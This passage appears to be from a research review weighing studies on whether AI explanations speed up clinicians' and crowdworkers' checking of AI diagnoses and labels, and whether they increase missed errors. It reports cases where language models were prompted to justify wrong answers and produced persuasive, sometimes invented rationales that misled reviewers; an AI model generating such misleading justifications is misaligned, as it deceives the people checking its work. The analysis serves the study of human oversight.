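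Practice alone should have made the second task faster than the first, but the second was slightly slower. This is some evidence that the boxes saved time, but readers also needed time to consider the label, which could have hidden an effect of practice. If practice took two seconds off each new task, the label must have added 2.7 seconds for the average to rise from 15.2 to 15.9 seconds, and the boxes saved only 2.2 of the apparent 4.2 seconds. For practice to explain all 4.2 seconds, the label would have had to add 4.9 seconds per photograph. This seems a lot for one word and a percentage, although a reader who disagrees with the label may well look again.

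Another reason for caution is that three of the six readers co-wrote the paper and had marked the lesions used to test the boxes. They knew what the boxes were for and had an interest in their success. The researchers also did no power calculation to estimate beforehand how many readings they needed. They analyzed the 360 readings in each task as independent, although these came from six people, so the very small p-values are a poor guide to how other ophthalmologists would respond.

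Two-thirds of the photographs showed disease, compared with about 27% in the collection they came from, and the model was wrong far more often than usual. Readers who notice that a system makes many mistakes may check it more carefully. The time saved and the reason for it could differ in routine screening, where most eyes are healthy and the model is more accurate.

### Three comparisons without a saving

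In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) ran a similar three-stage study on fetal ultrasound scans. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of the fetus from 65 images in each stage, first unaided, then with an AI model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans, and the explanation showed those earlier images and heat maps. For example, the model might estimate that a fetus is about 30 weeks old because its scan resembles that of another fetus at 30 weeks.

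The clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image with the estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues report this under the heading "Explanations did not slow participants", because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). But the ten clinicians worked at very different speeds, and the test did not account for the same ten taking part in both stages. On the published figures, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 seconds faster to about 14 seconds slower, so the study is too imprecise to show whether explanations speed up or slow down checking. The explanation stage came last, which should have favoured it, but there was still no visible time saving.

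The explanation may have been hard to use for checking. A sonographer can see that two scans look alike, but resemblance is weak evidence of a fetus's age. Some participants said the explanations helped, while others found them confusing or noticed that the model estimated age in a different way than they did. The average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop could be due to chance. The task was also unusual for the participants, who had not trained to estimate age by eye and who entered a number instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

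For skin lesions, there is evidence about where doctors look but not about how long they take to decide. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they classified magnified images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. Each dermatologist saw 16 images with an AI model's label and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an explanation that named the features behind the label and outlined them on the image.

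The researchers counted fixations, the brief moments when the eye rests on one point. When the dermatologists agreed with the model, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image with the label and 16.7 with the explanation. When they disagreed, the average rose from 19.6 to 22.7. Over all cases, they made about 2.5 more fixations per image with the explanation. An average fixation lasted 0.31 seconds, so they looked for about three-quarters of a second longer. That increase is small, and their average accuracy on melanomas and moles rose by 2.8 points. But the change in viewing time is in the opposite direction from the retinal result, even though these doctors had seen the images before.

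In the study of software that marks brief arousals in sleep recordings, scoring took longer with the explanations than with the marks alone.

Supporting evidence may save more time with retinal photographs than with skin images because the reader has more to search. A retinal photograph shows a wide field in which a few dots may decide the diagnosis, so a box around them can replace most of the search. A magnified image of a mole shows one lesion that nearly fills the picture. The dermatologist already knows where to look and has to decide what she is seeing, so an outline saves her little time, and the text beside it adds to her reading. This fits the idea that evidence saves time by narrowing a search, but the studies can't confirm it because they also differ in their software, readers and methods.

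### Boxes compared with a typical example

A randomised experiment in 2022 gives some further support to that idea, although it had no group that saw a diagnosis without an explanation. In the experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and then accepted, changed or rejected the advice. Part of the experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes around the abnormal parts of the patient's X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's.

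The physicians looked at the X-ray first, and the experiment timed only how long they then spent on the advice. When the advice was right, they took an average of 19.0 seconds with the boxes and 22.7 with the typical example. When it was wrong, they took 19.6 and 23.5. Boxes were about four seconds faster in both cases, but the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was faster than none.

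When the advice was right, people checked it faster with boxes for six of the eight X-rays, including those showing a collapsed lung, a broken rib and a dislocated joint. They were slower with boxes for a normal X-ray and for one showing pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs and often spreads over a large area. The normal X-ray had nothing to point to, and the one with oedema may have had no single place that settled the diagnosis. With only eight X-rays, this pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that the five seconds saved on healthy retinas more likely came from practice, or from searching less, than from seeing better evidence.

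The time saved on wrong advice may not mean that physicians checked it effectively. Those who saw boxes rejected the wrong advice in favour of the correct diagnosis in 23.6% of cases, compared with 26.1% for those who saw the typical example. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that physicians used the boxes to find the system's mistakes.

### What an explanation costs to read

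Explanations of predictions from a patient's record can take much longer to look at than a box. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten Italian clinicians to judge predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to go into hospital. The models used 23 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing difficulties and white blood cell count. The clinicians saw three explanations for each patient, and two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could time them.

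Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the feature scores. They spent between 20 and 30 seconds on a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the facts and the outcome depend on one another. They took longest, over 30 seconds, on a decision tree, which leads to the prediction through a series of conditions. One, an emergency physician, particularly liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors use. He still spent the most time on it, so a format that feels natural isn't necessarily quick to use.

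These times are probably too high for ordinary use, because talking slows people down and their comments sometimes ran from one explanation into the next. They are also only a rough guide, since they come from two people. But even 17 seconds is longer than the ophthalmologists needed, on average, to check a whole retinal photograph with only a label. Bergomi and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations saved the clinicians any time elsewhere.

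The time spent reading also did not help the two clinicians find errors. Each saw ten predictions, five of which were wrong, and agreed with nine, so each accepted at least four wrong predictions.

Some work may leave clinicians no time to check an explanation. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 54 medical professionals about two kinds of coloured overlay that explain why software has reported a polyp. One respondent objected that "we do not have enough time to check the explanation" during the procedure. Another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work.

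Most of the doctors Hicks and colleagues surveyed preferred to have an explanation, and most wanted it both during and after the procedure. However, they were judging still images in an online survey, where studying an overlay did not take their attention away from a patient. The survey did not time anyone, so it shows what doctors would like, which may differ from what they could use during a procedure.

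### Large savings compared with no AI

The largest reported savings come from studies that compared AI assistance with unaided reading. In *NV-Reason-CT*, the two radiologists reported their own times, and the average time per scan halved when they had the model's reasoning and a draft report. They also rated this help on each of the ten scans. In all 20 ratings, they strongly agreed that it reduced the time needed to write the report, and in 19 that it helped them reach a decision faster.

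This suggests that the radiologists felt a benefit beyond saved typing, but on their second reading they were comparing the model's reasoning with findings they already knew, since they reported having missed nothing the first time. In a normal check, a radiologist would see the scan for the first time alongside the reasoning, would still have to identify the findings, and could take considerably longer.

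Repeated reading causes the same problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without heat maps and then with them. Reading time fell by about 25%, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Even if the model's guess was on the screen both times, the radiologists may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had already assessed the images.

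Other studies report time savings from AI assistance as a whole. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, four radiologists read mammograms 19.5% faster with AI, saving more than a minute, with no clear change in accuracy. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI reduced the average reading time for brain scans from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds, and readers found more aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries). The least experienced readers saved the most time, 64 seconds per scan, but they may also have raised more false alarms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

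An average can also improve when only a few people benefit. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports that the median reading time across all readings fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. Most of that drop seems to come from one of the six readers, whose median fell from 9 seconds to 3. The medians of the other five each changed by less than a second, and two of those five readers showed no clear change.

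We can't assume that either the label or the explanation produced these savings, and the ophthalmologists were no faster with a label alone. For some systems, the label and the explanation are hard to separate even in principle. If software reports an aneurysm by marking a spot on an artery, the mark is both the guess and the evidence for it. A bare label would say only that the scan contains an aneurysm somewhere, which few hospitals would want. For such a system, the practical question is whether adding anything to the mark, such as a written description, saves more time.

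A better study would not be difficult to run where the guess and the evidence can be separated. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* already has several of the necessary parts. Its readers judged skeletal maturity from X-rays in two sessions at least a week apart, with the cases in random order, and were timed from opening the image to confirming the decision. But they all worked unaided in the first session and received the model's guess and heat map together in the second. Adding a third session with the guess alone, and varying the order of sessions between readers, would have made it possible to measure the heat map's separate effect.

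## Do people checking text answers and labels work faster with explanations?

Software also makes guesses about text. It may fill in a table from scientific articles or sort comments by topic, and someone then has to check each entry. With text, researchers can easily separate a guess from its support by showing the same entry with a quoted passage, with a written rationale, or with only the original document. Most people in these experiments were students or members of the public, who may check less carefully than specialists and have less at stake.

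### One answer, three kinds of support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people in the United States tables of facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five entries, such as where the research took place and what it found, and participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries were wrong. The researchers had created these by asking the same model for plausible mistakes. For example, a study in Scotland might appear as a study in Alberta, Canada.

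There were three groups of 54 participants. One group could open the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search formula picked as the closest match to the entry's wording. The last group saw only a written rationale from the language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct decision | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
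| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right entries accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries accepted, i.e. missed errors | 26% | 19% | 60% |

*The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.*

The people who read a rationale were the fastest, but they missed about three in five errors. Their overall accuracy was still only five points lower than that of the people with the whole article, a difference that could be due to chance. The people with three paragraphs were 12.8 seconds (28%) faster per entry than those with the whole article and seem to have missed no more errors.

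The group with the whole article saw the guess and the case, as a reviewer given a bare label would. The other two groups saw the guess and an explanation, but couldn't open the article. They may therefore have saved time partly because they had less to read, and not only because they knew where to look. A reviewer with both the paragraphs and the article might save less time, because she would sometimes read the article when the paragraphs weren't enough to judge the guess.

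The times also cover only correct decisions, which probably makes the rationale group look faster. Based on the figures in the table, people in that group were accepting a correct entry in about 85% of the timed decisions, compared with about 74% in the group with the whole article. Accepting a correct entry is probably quicker than rejecting a wrong one, because people can stop reading once they find the fact.

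When shown only three paragraphs, people rejected about 16% of the correct entries. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants preferred to reject an entry they couldn't fully confirm. They also analyzed short facts, such as a location, separately from lists and summaries that drew on several parts of the article, and the results fit this explanation. For short facts, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the rationale than with the whole article. They may also have been less accurate with the three paragraphs than with the whole article, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A diagnosis based on one visible lesion is more like a short fact, while one based on a patient's whole history is more like a summary.

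Irons and colleagues explain the missed errors using research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people do a task better, but those that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice when something has gone wrong. The three paragraphs only showed readers relevant text, while the rationale also recommended a conclusion.

The experiment may exaggerate this effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each entry and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify every entry, right or wrong. The model sometimes produced a rationale against a wrong entry anyway, and the researchers kept those rationales unchanged. Participants who believed that a second system had independently confirmed an entry had a sensible reason to accept it. They might have been more careful if they had known about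 the instruction to justify every entry.

With the rationale, people spent 7.6 fewer seconds per entry than with the three paragraphs, but missed about 12 more errors per hundred entries. By Lijo's break-even measure, if missed errors are the only drawback, the rationale is worth using only when missing an error is no worse than losing about a minute. People also wrongly rejected about ten fewer entries per hundred with the rationale, so the break-even time would be higher for someone who had to look up every rejected entry again.

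### When the rationale replaces the evidence

An earlier experiment found the same combination of speed and missed errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons.

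Each participant judged 20 claims. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT used the same Wikipedia text to argue that the claim was true or false. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, participants took 2.53 minutes per claim and judged 73% of claims correctly. With ChatGPT's explanation, they took 1.01 minutes and got 74% right. People who saw only the claim got 59% right.

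Much of the time saved was probably reading time. Ten paragraphs of 188 words each would take more than seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so even the people who took 2.53 minutes must have skimmed. Because no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, the experiment can't show whether the reasons made people faster than the verdict alone would have.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Si and colleagues compared people's accuracy on those claims with their accuracy on the rest:

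| What participants saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Rationale and Wikipedia paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its rationale did worse than people who were given no help. They also spent about as long on wrong rationales as on right ones, so there was little sign that the errors made them think more carefully.

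When people did reject a wrong rationale, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A reader who has only the rationale can check whether it is consistent, but not whether its facts are true. Current models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and should make fewer mistakes on claims like these. They may also contradict themselves less often, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to notice without the source.

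Si and colleagues tried to make readers more critical by having ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided rationale was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. For a system that is right 78% of the time, readers' overall accuracy would be about 69%, lower than with the one-sided rationale.

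ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply stated that he ranked third. Participants often chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and they had no source to check the two arguments against. Fok and Weld's proposal to draw the shortest path to each of the maze's three exits also presents the alternatives together, but a person can trace those paths on the maze itself.

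Giving people the Wikipedia paragraphs as well as the rationale removed the time saving. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people given the paragraphs alone. They caught 43% of ChatGPT's mistakes, compared with 35% for people given only the rationale, but that difference could be due to chance. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

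### Do people still look at the evidence?

In the experiments by Irons and by Si, people who saw only a rationale could not choose whether to consult the source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people that choice in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 crowdworkers to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents for each claim. One group saw only a bare label, made up of the verdict and a certainty score. Another also saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw a rationale for how certain the system was.

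When shown only the label, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% when they also saw a rationale. The rationales summarised and quoted the documents, so some participants may have felt they already knew what was in them. They didn't necessarily finish sooner, because each rationale was several numbered points long and also took time to read.

These people didn't clearly miss more errors. The system was wrong on half the claims. Participants chose to use its wrong verdicts 36% of the time with the bare label, 39% with the rationale for the verdict and 32% with the rationale for the certainty score, but these differences could be due to chance. They chose to use its right verdicts between 71% and 76% of the time in all three groups.

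One likely reason is that anyone who found a rationale odd could look at the evidence at once. Some participants said that comparing the rationale with the evidence helped them spot mistakes in the system's logic. They also had only two options, to use the system's verdict or "do more research", so someone with a vague doubt could decline a verdict without deciding that it was wrong. A radiologist with a full list of scans can't postpone every doubtful case.

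The participants also knew that someone was studying how they used the system, and Warren and colleagues had redesigned the task after early testers ignored the AI and just read the documents. Even so, nearly everyone opened some evidence. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with links to outside websites, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time, so putting the evidence on the same screen may matter as much as providing it.

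### Highlighting the facts behind an argument

A rationale can also show where each of its facts comes from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat a question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever they appeared in the rationale. Each fact had the same colour in both places, so a reader could trace a number in the rationale back to the question.

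To test whether this made checking easier, they asked 63 students to judge ten answers each. Some questions were arithmetic word problems, and others were about a short passage of text. The answers came from a set in which half were wrong. All the students saw the model's reasoning, but only some saw the colours.

Students took 47.26 seconds per answer with the highlights, 24% less than the 62.38 seconds they took without them. With highlights, they accepted more of the right answers (84% instead of 79%), but also more of the wrong ones (45% instead of 28%). Everyone saw the written reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding highlights to it. It doesn't test whether an answer with reasoning is faster to check than an answer alone.

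The mistakes that students missed show how this can happen. In one passage, an American football player scored two field goals in the fourth quarter and then another to end the game. The question was how many he had scored in that quarter. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two" instead of three. In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours led readers to facts that were in the question, but the mistakes came from a fact that wasn't highlighted or from a calculation with the highlighted ones.

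The highlights point to evidence in the case, yet students who had them missed more errors, which complicates the distinction between locating evidence and recommending a decision. The highlights were added to an argument that already recommended an answer, and they may have made that argument look better supported than it was. The boxes on the retinal software's false alarms could mislead a specialist in the same way.

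The way Nguyen and colleagues handled slow answers may account for some of the difference. Students had two minutes per answer, and if they ran out of time, the researchers recorded a rejection. This counted as a caught error if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That alone would make them look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones, which is the pattern in the results. The gain from highlights on right answers could also be due to chance, because students varied widely and each group had only about 30, but the loss on wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance.

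Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy, because in practice language models are right much more than half the time. On their figures, highlights would do so when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise students' overall accuracy from about 78% to about 82%, but would also raise the number of missed errors from 2.8 to 4.5 per hundred answers.

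### Labels that save no time

Suggested labels without explanations may not make people faster, even when people adopt most of them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 350 crowdworkers label quotations from community discussions, which produced 7,000 annotations. The workers chose from a list of themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by a language model.

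In the main set of quotations, people working alone took an average of 54.3 seconds. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions highlighted took 66.2 seconds, and those who saw them listed below the quotation took about 78 seconds. Those who saw a list from another model, Llama, took 91.1 seconds. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that this extra question may explain the increase. So the suggestions may not have slowed people down, but there is no sign that they saved time.

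The suggestions changed people's answers. When five people chose themes for a quotation without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. Choosing themes is a matter of interpretation, so a theme that people hadn't thought of wasn't necessarily wrong. But people who saw the suggestions spent at least as long as those who didn't and still agreed with GPT-4 much more often, so a long review time doesn't guarantee an independent check.

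The quotations averaged 592 characters, or roughly a hundred words. A person has to read all of a text that short with or without a label, and if there is a label, she also has to compare the text with it. The ophthalmologists in the retinal study were also no faster with the label alone, although they had much more to search.

Two other reports did find that labels saved time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people first checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. The second task took about 50% longer, so the labels saved about a third of the time. With only two people, this could reflect how they happened to work. They were also making quick, intuitive judgements, so they may have had little reason to study a plausible-looking label.

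*LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) reports a larger saving. A language model made the first set of annotations on medical documents, and people then corrected them. Human time fell from 26.67 minutes per document to 11.32, with only a slight loss of quality. But in the comparison group, people made the first annotations as well as the corrections, so most of the saving could have come from skipping the first stage rather than from faster checking.

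These three experiments did not test explanations. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*. They compared showing people a language model's label and its explanation with showing them only the label or giving them no help.

In one task, participants judged how two sentences related, for example whether one followed from the other, and were more accurate with the model's label and explanation than with the label alone. In the other, they identified the position a text took on an issue, and no condition was clearly better. When the model's label was wrong, seeing it made people less accurate than working alone, but adding the explanation made no further difference. The summary by Megagon Labs, a research laboratory involved in the work, gives results for accuracy but not time, so it doesn't show whether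 the explanations made people faster or slower.

The result on wrong labels suggests another reading of Si and colleagues' experiment. Participants who read the rationale knew what ChatGPT had concluded, while those who read Wikipedia paragraphs didn't. Some of the errors people made with wrong rationales may have come from the verdict itself, and people might have followed a bare "false" almost as readily. This is a harder way to explain Irons and colleagues' results, because all of their participants saw the same entries. But their rationale added a second verdict on top of the entry, and the people who read it had no article to compare it with.

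### Searching long documents

The strongest case for explanations that locate evidence comes from work with much longer documents. When the defendant in a US debt lawsuit doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, deciding the case on the papers the plaintiff filed. Someone still has to check that those papers meet the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year to check. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case, and the files average about 55 pages.

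In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another common problem was an amount that didn't match across the documents. They then built an assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement met and supports its recommendation with quotations and tables highlighted in the original files.

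The experiment tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had more time than court staff do. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement than students working alone, and 6.0% more accurate. The time saved reached 34% on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The other experiments found a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but here both improved. Because the comparison was with no AI at all, the experiment can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendation.

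Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, perhaps because they add text to read and readers still have to find the supporting passage, which highlighting would show them.

The length of the document probably matters too, since an explanation can save a lot of searching in a 55-page court file but almost none in a hundred-word quotation. Longer documents don't always make explanations safer, though, because they also increase the time a busy reviewer can save by accepting the recommendation without reading the document. That was the quickest way to work in the experiments by Irons and by Si, where a rationale took the place of the source.

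The law students, who could look up the words behind a recommendation, didn't miss more errors when they saw one, but the students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment missed more even with the evidence close at hand. The reason may be that the law students' evidence came closer to settling the answer. If the law requires a creditor to sue within four years of the last payment, the dates of that payment and the lawsuit nearly decide the matter, much as the sentence about Ulm settles where Einstein was born. But highlighting two numbers in an arithmetic problem doesn't show that the model multiplied them correctly.

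Some of the court's requirements are harder to check from a quotation. For example, the complaint has to include a contract or credit statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt. The assistant can highlight the page if it finds one, but it has nothing to highlight if it reports that there isn't one. The reviewer then has the same problem as a specialist checking a healthy retina.

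## Does an explanation make reviewers miss more wrong diagnoses?

Members of the public seem to miss more wrong diagnoses when they see a written explanation than when they see only the diagnosis. Clinicians seem harder to mislead, but two recent experiments found conflicting results on whether an explanation helps them, and neither included enough wrong diagnoses to measure missed errors precisely.

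### Members of the public

In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. All of them saw the AI's label and confidence score. Some saw nothing more, while the rest also saw one kind of explanation: a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change over all images |
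|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Label plus heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Label plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Label plus written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Percentage points, compared with judging without AI. The figures come from the preprint.*

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who gave up a correct answer to follow the AI's wrong guess had missed an error. When the AI was wrong, people lost 6.5 points more with the rationale than with the bare label. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, the extra loss was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the true effect could be small.

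Across the four rows, the more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at judging whether it was right. The rationale still produced the largest overall gain because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. On these figures, the rationale would give higher average accuracy than the bare label for any system that is right more than about 58% of the time.

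GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, wrote the rationales but didn't make the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues gave it each image with the label from their own model, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis. In one case, a harmless but unusual mole was labeled melanoma, and the rationale included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Invented signs were rare in the rationales, which more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. A person without training can look for asymmetry but doesn't know how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be.

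People also seemed to pay little attention to how good a rationale was. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and when the AI was right, even a poorly rated rationale raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map did. Those who never got an image right when the AI was wrong had also been less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else), so the people with the most to gain from the AI were the least able to catch its mistakes.

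*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with factual questions and also measured how long people took. The study gave 308 adults in the United States eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, with links to three sources, or with both.

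| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time when right | Time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 s | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 s | 63 s |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 s | 83 s |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 s | 86 s |

Few experiments measure both review time and missed errors against a label alone. In the one by Kim and colleagues, the explanation led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and saved no time. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the study used questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

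### Primary care physicians

The 153 primary care physicians in the skin study had a harder task, since they had to name the disease themselves. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) summarizes the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The bare label improved the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written rationale improved it by 17.7. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rationale helped more than the label alone.

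When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians rely on their own expertise and resist the AI's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

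That may be true, but accuracy is a poor measure of missed errors in this task. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases. If a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another because the AI suggests it, she has missed an error, but her accuracy doesn't change. Physicians could therefore have accepted many of the AI's wrong diagnoses without lowering their accuracy.

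Xu and colleagues also counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. This measure has the same problem. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong guesses on average. If those cases were as hard as the rest, about three-quarters of the physicians would have got all of them wrong even if they had ignored the AI. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among 320 medical students who did the same task. That fits the idea that expertise protects people, but if the students were less accurate on their own, more of them would meet the definition anyway, which would account for some of the difference.

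The physicians didn't accept all of the AI's diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first answer was right in only about a third, even with its help. So in most of the cases where the AI was right, they gave a different first answer, though many listed the right disease second or third. Their caution may have prevented some errors, but it also led to many wrong first answers.

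Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they saw the rationale (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). That could help a physician decide which patients to refer to a specialist, even if the rationale doesn't improve her own diagnosis.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 as "standard output", as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

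| | Standard output | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| AI's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, i.e. missed errors | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

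*Where the table gives a range, acceptance depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.*

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with the step-by-step reasoning than with the standard output (P = 0.040). But in the example Spitzer and colleagues print, the standard output also gives three sentences of reasons for the diagnosis. The experiment therefore mostly compares a long explanation with a short one, and doesn't test either against a diagnosis alone.

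The last row of the table shows that radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the standard output. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise the AI's errors. But the AI was wrong in only four cases with the reasoning and five with the standard output, so the difference in missed errors could plausibly be 12 points or more in either direction.

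Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from correct diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step increased the number it got right from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. That alone could have raised the radiologists' accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The radiologists were also somewhat more willing to accept a correct diagnosis when they saw the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. When they kept only the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a statistically significant advantage. Radiologists got about 94% of those cases right with the reasoning and 90% with the standard output. Such high scores suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of these cases, which makes them a poor test of how well people catch its errors. In another analysis, the researchers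 kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning still had an advantage. But when they adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, the advantage over the standard output shrank to 2.5 points.

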